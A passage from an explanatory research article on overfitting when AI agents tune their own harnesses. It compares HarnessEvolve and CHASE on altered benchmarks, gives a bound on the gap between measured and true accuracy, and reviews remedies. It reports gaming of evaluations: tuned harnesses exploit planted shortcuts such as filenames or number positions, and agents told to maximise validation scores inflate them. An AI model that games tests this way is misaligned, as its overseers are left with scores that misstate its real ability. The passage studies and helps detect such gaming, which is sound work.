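| Syn-Ledger, HarnessEvolve | 11.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Syn-Ledger, CHASE | 5.3 points | 23.1 points |
| OfficeQA tuning questions, CHASE's first attempt | 8.2 points | −5.1 points |

The SWE-Bench Pro result comes from 21 held-out tasks in an altered version of the benchmark, which put tags around the issue and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. HarnessEvolve lost more than half its gain, but with five attempts per task, its lead over the original harness shrank from nine successful runs to four, out of 105, which is weak evidence on its own. CHASE also had an advantage because it had already tuned its harness against the same alteration.

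The evidence from Syn-Ledger is stronger. Zhu and colleagues built known shortcuts into this set of accounting tasks, such as shorter filenames for the documents that contain the evidence. On 208 held-out tasks, HarnessEvolve lost 8.7 points (95% interval 2.4 to 14.9). Removing the shortcuts also cut the original harness's score from 82% to 15%, so the model had depended heavily on them before any tuning.

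On OfficeQA, the alteration marked retrieved text as context for a table. The first tuned harness did better than the original before this change and worse after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the tuned harness relied on the usual position of units and notes, but they did not establish this.

A search for damaging alterations can produce lucky results, like a search for better harnesses. On OfficeQA, one alteration appeared to remove 10.2 points of gain on the questions used to find it, but only 4.2 points on fresh ones. CHASE therefore accepts an alteration only after a test on separate tasks. The search takes many tokens, and tuning with CHASE used 2.4 times as many as tuning with HarnessCompass. Once someone has found a good alteration, testing another agent on it takes only one more evaluation.

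### Why simple strategies should overfit less

Researchers have reused some machine-learning benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) attribute this to the simplicity of successful strategies. An agent may train hundreds of models and check each one on the same validation data, but its final strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. A description that short can contain little information about accidental details of the validation data.

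The mathematics is a matter of counting. Suppose the validation data can influence the final model only by selecting one of M possible messages, and the list of messages was fixed beforehand. With n validation examples, the gap between measured and true accuracy is at most

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

except with probability δ. More possible messages give more chances for a lucky match, but the logarithm makes this effect grow slowly.

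Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, including images, text and census data. One Claude agent searched for good models using validation scores. Another model summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data alone. It beat the original result or came within 5% of it at 38 of 41 points in the searches. Without a summary, the fresh agent only matched the first attempt.

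They also told the searching agent only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best. It did as well as an agent that saw full scores on all eight datasets.

In a third experiment, they gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, validation results were more than 10% better than results on held-out data. None of these inflated results survived a 128-token summary, but the summary test also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 points.

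These results are good evidence that agents that see only scores tend to find strategies that work on new data of the same kind. They are consistent with the ALFWorld findings, where most tuned harnesses also did well on new games. But ALFWorld differs in several ways from the conditions the argument assumes.

The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the validation data, so it does not cover an ALFWorld game with instructions in a person's own words. It also depends on the agent having no information about the validation data except what it gets through the feedback. That condition fails if Opus had already seen ALFWorld in training, as coding models had seen SWE-bench.

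The formula's limit on the error also depends on the number of tasks. With 50 attempts, up to seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the limit is 4.7 points. With only 50 validation examples, about the size of the ALFWorld tuning set, it is 47 points, which is too large to help judge a gain.

A short strategy can also be a shortcut. For example, "Choose the option that mentions a stronger result" works on every LiveMath question that has such an option. A fresh agent given that sentence could reproduce the gain without being any better at mathematics.

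### What each remedy catches

Suppose a program writes all the test requests for the shop's refund agent and always puts the order number before any other number. During tuning, a model adds a rule that treats the first number in a message as the order number. The rule works on every test request but fails when a real customer begins, "I paid $40 for a kettle".

| Remedy | Catches rules for particular tasks | Catches the order-number rule |
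|---|---|---|
| Secret test set | yes | no, if the same program wrote it |
| Few looks at the test set | keeps the test set useful for this | no |
| Altered formats | only on held-out tasks | yes, if someone changes the position of the number |
| Fresh requests from customers | yes | yes, if enough customers mention another number first |
| Reading the changes | usually | yes, if the reader recognises the problem |

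Kapoor and colleagues recommend keeping test tasks secret because developers can program the answers to a public test into an agent, and models can learn them in training. Secrecy would have made little difference on ALFWorld, because the program was not tuned on the held-out games and won them with rules that apply to every game.

A developer who rarely checks the test set, or learns only whether a new version beat the last one, can fit less to the set's accidental details. But neither restriction can reveal a regularity that the whole set shares. Using a validation set to choose the final harness has the same weakness. When Ding and colleagues did this with Meta-Harness, held-out scores rose in 10 of 16 cases and fell in the other 6.

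Altered formats are most useful when a developer can guess what might change in practice. For the refund agent, a program could reorder the sentences in each request and rename the fields in the tools' results. People should check that the right answer stays the same, since a change such as lowering the refund limit from $100 to $20 would create a different task.

New customer requests test the agent on the work it will do, and nobody has to guess which regularity it relies on. Kapoor and colleagues similarly suggest testing shopping agents on real shopping sites. But someone has to work out the correct outcome for each request, and old requests go out of date when products or policies change.

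Reading the changes is the easiest remedy for a team with one harness. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmark developers can't inspect every submitted agent, but a team can read the 503 lines that a model added to its own code. Counting model calls is even quicker, and would have shown that the ALFWorld program made none. If a rule looks suspicious, the team can disable it and rerun the tests, as Ding and colleagues did. If the tuned agent makes more model calls than before, the team should also give the original agent the same number of calls.

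Reading a harness can reveal a shortcut, but it can't show that the other changes are useful. The reviewers found no shortcuts in the two SWE-bench harnesses that did worse on held-out tasks.
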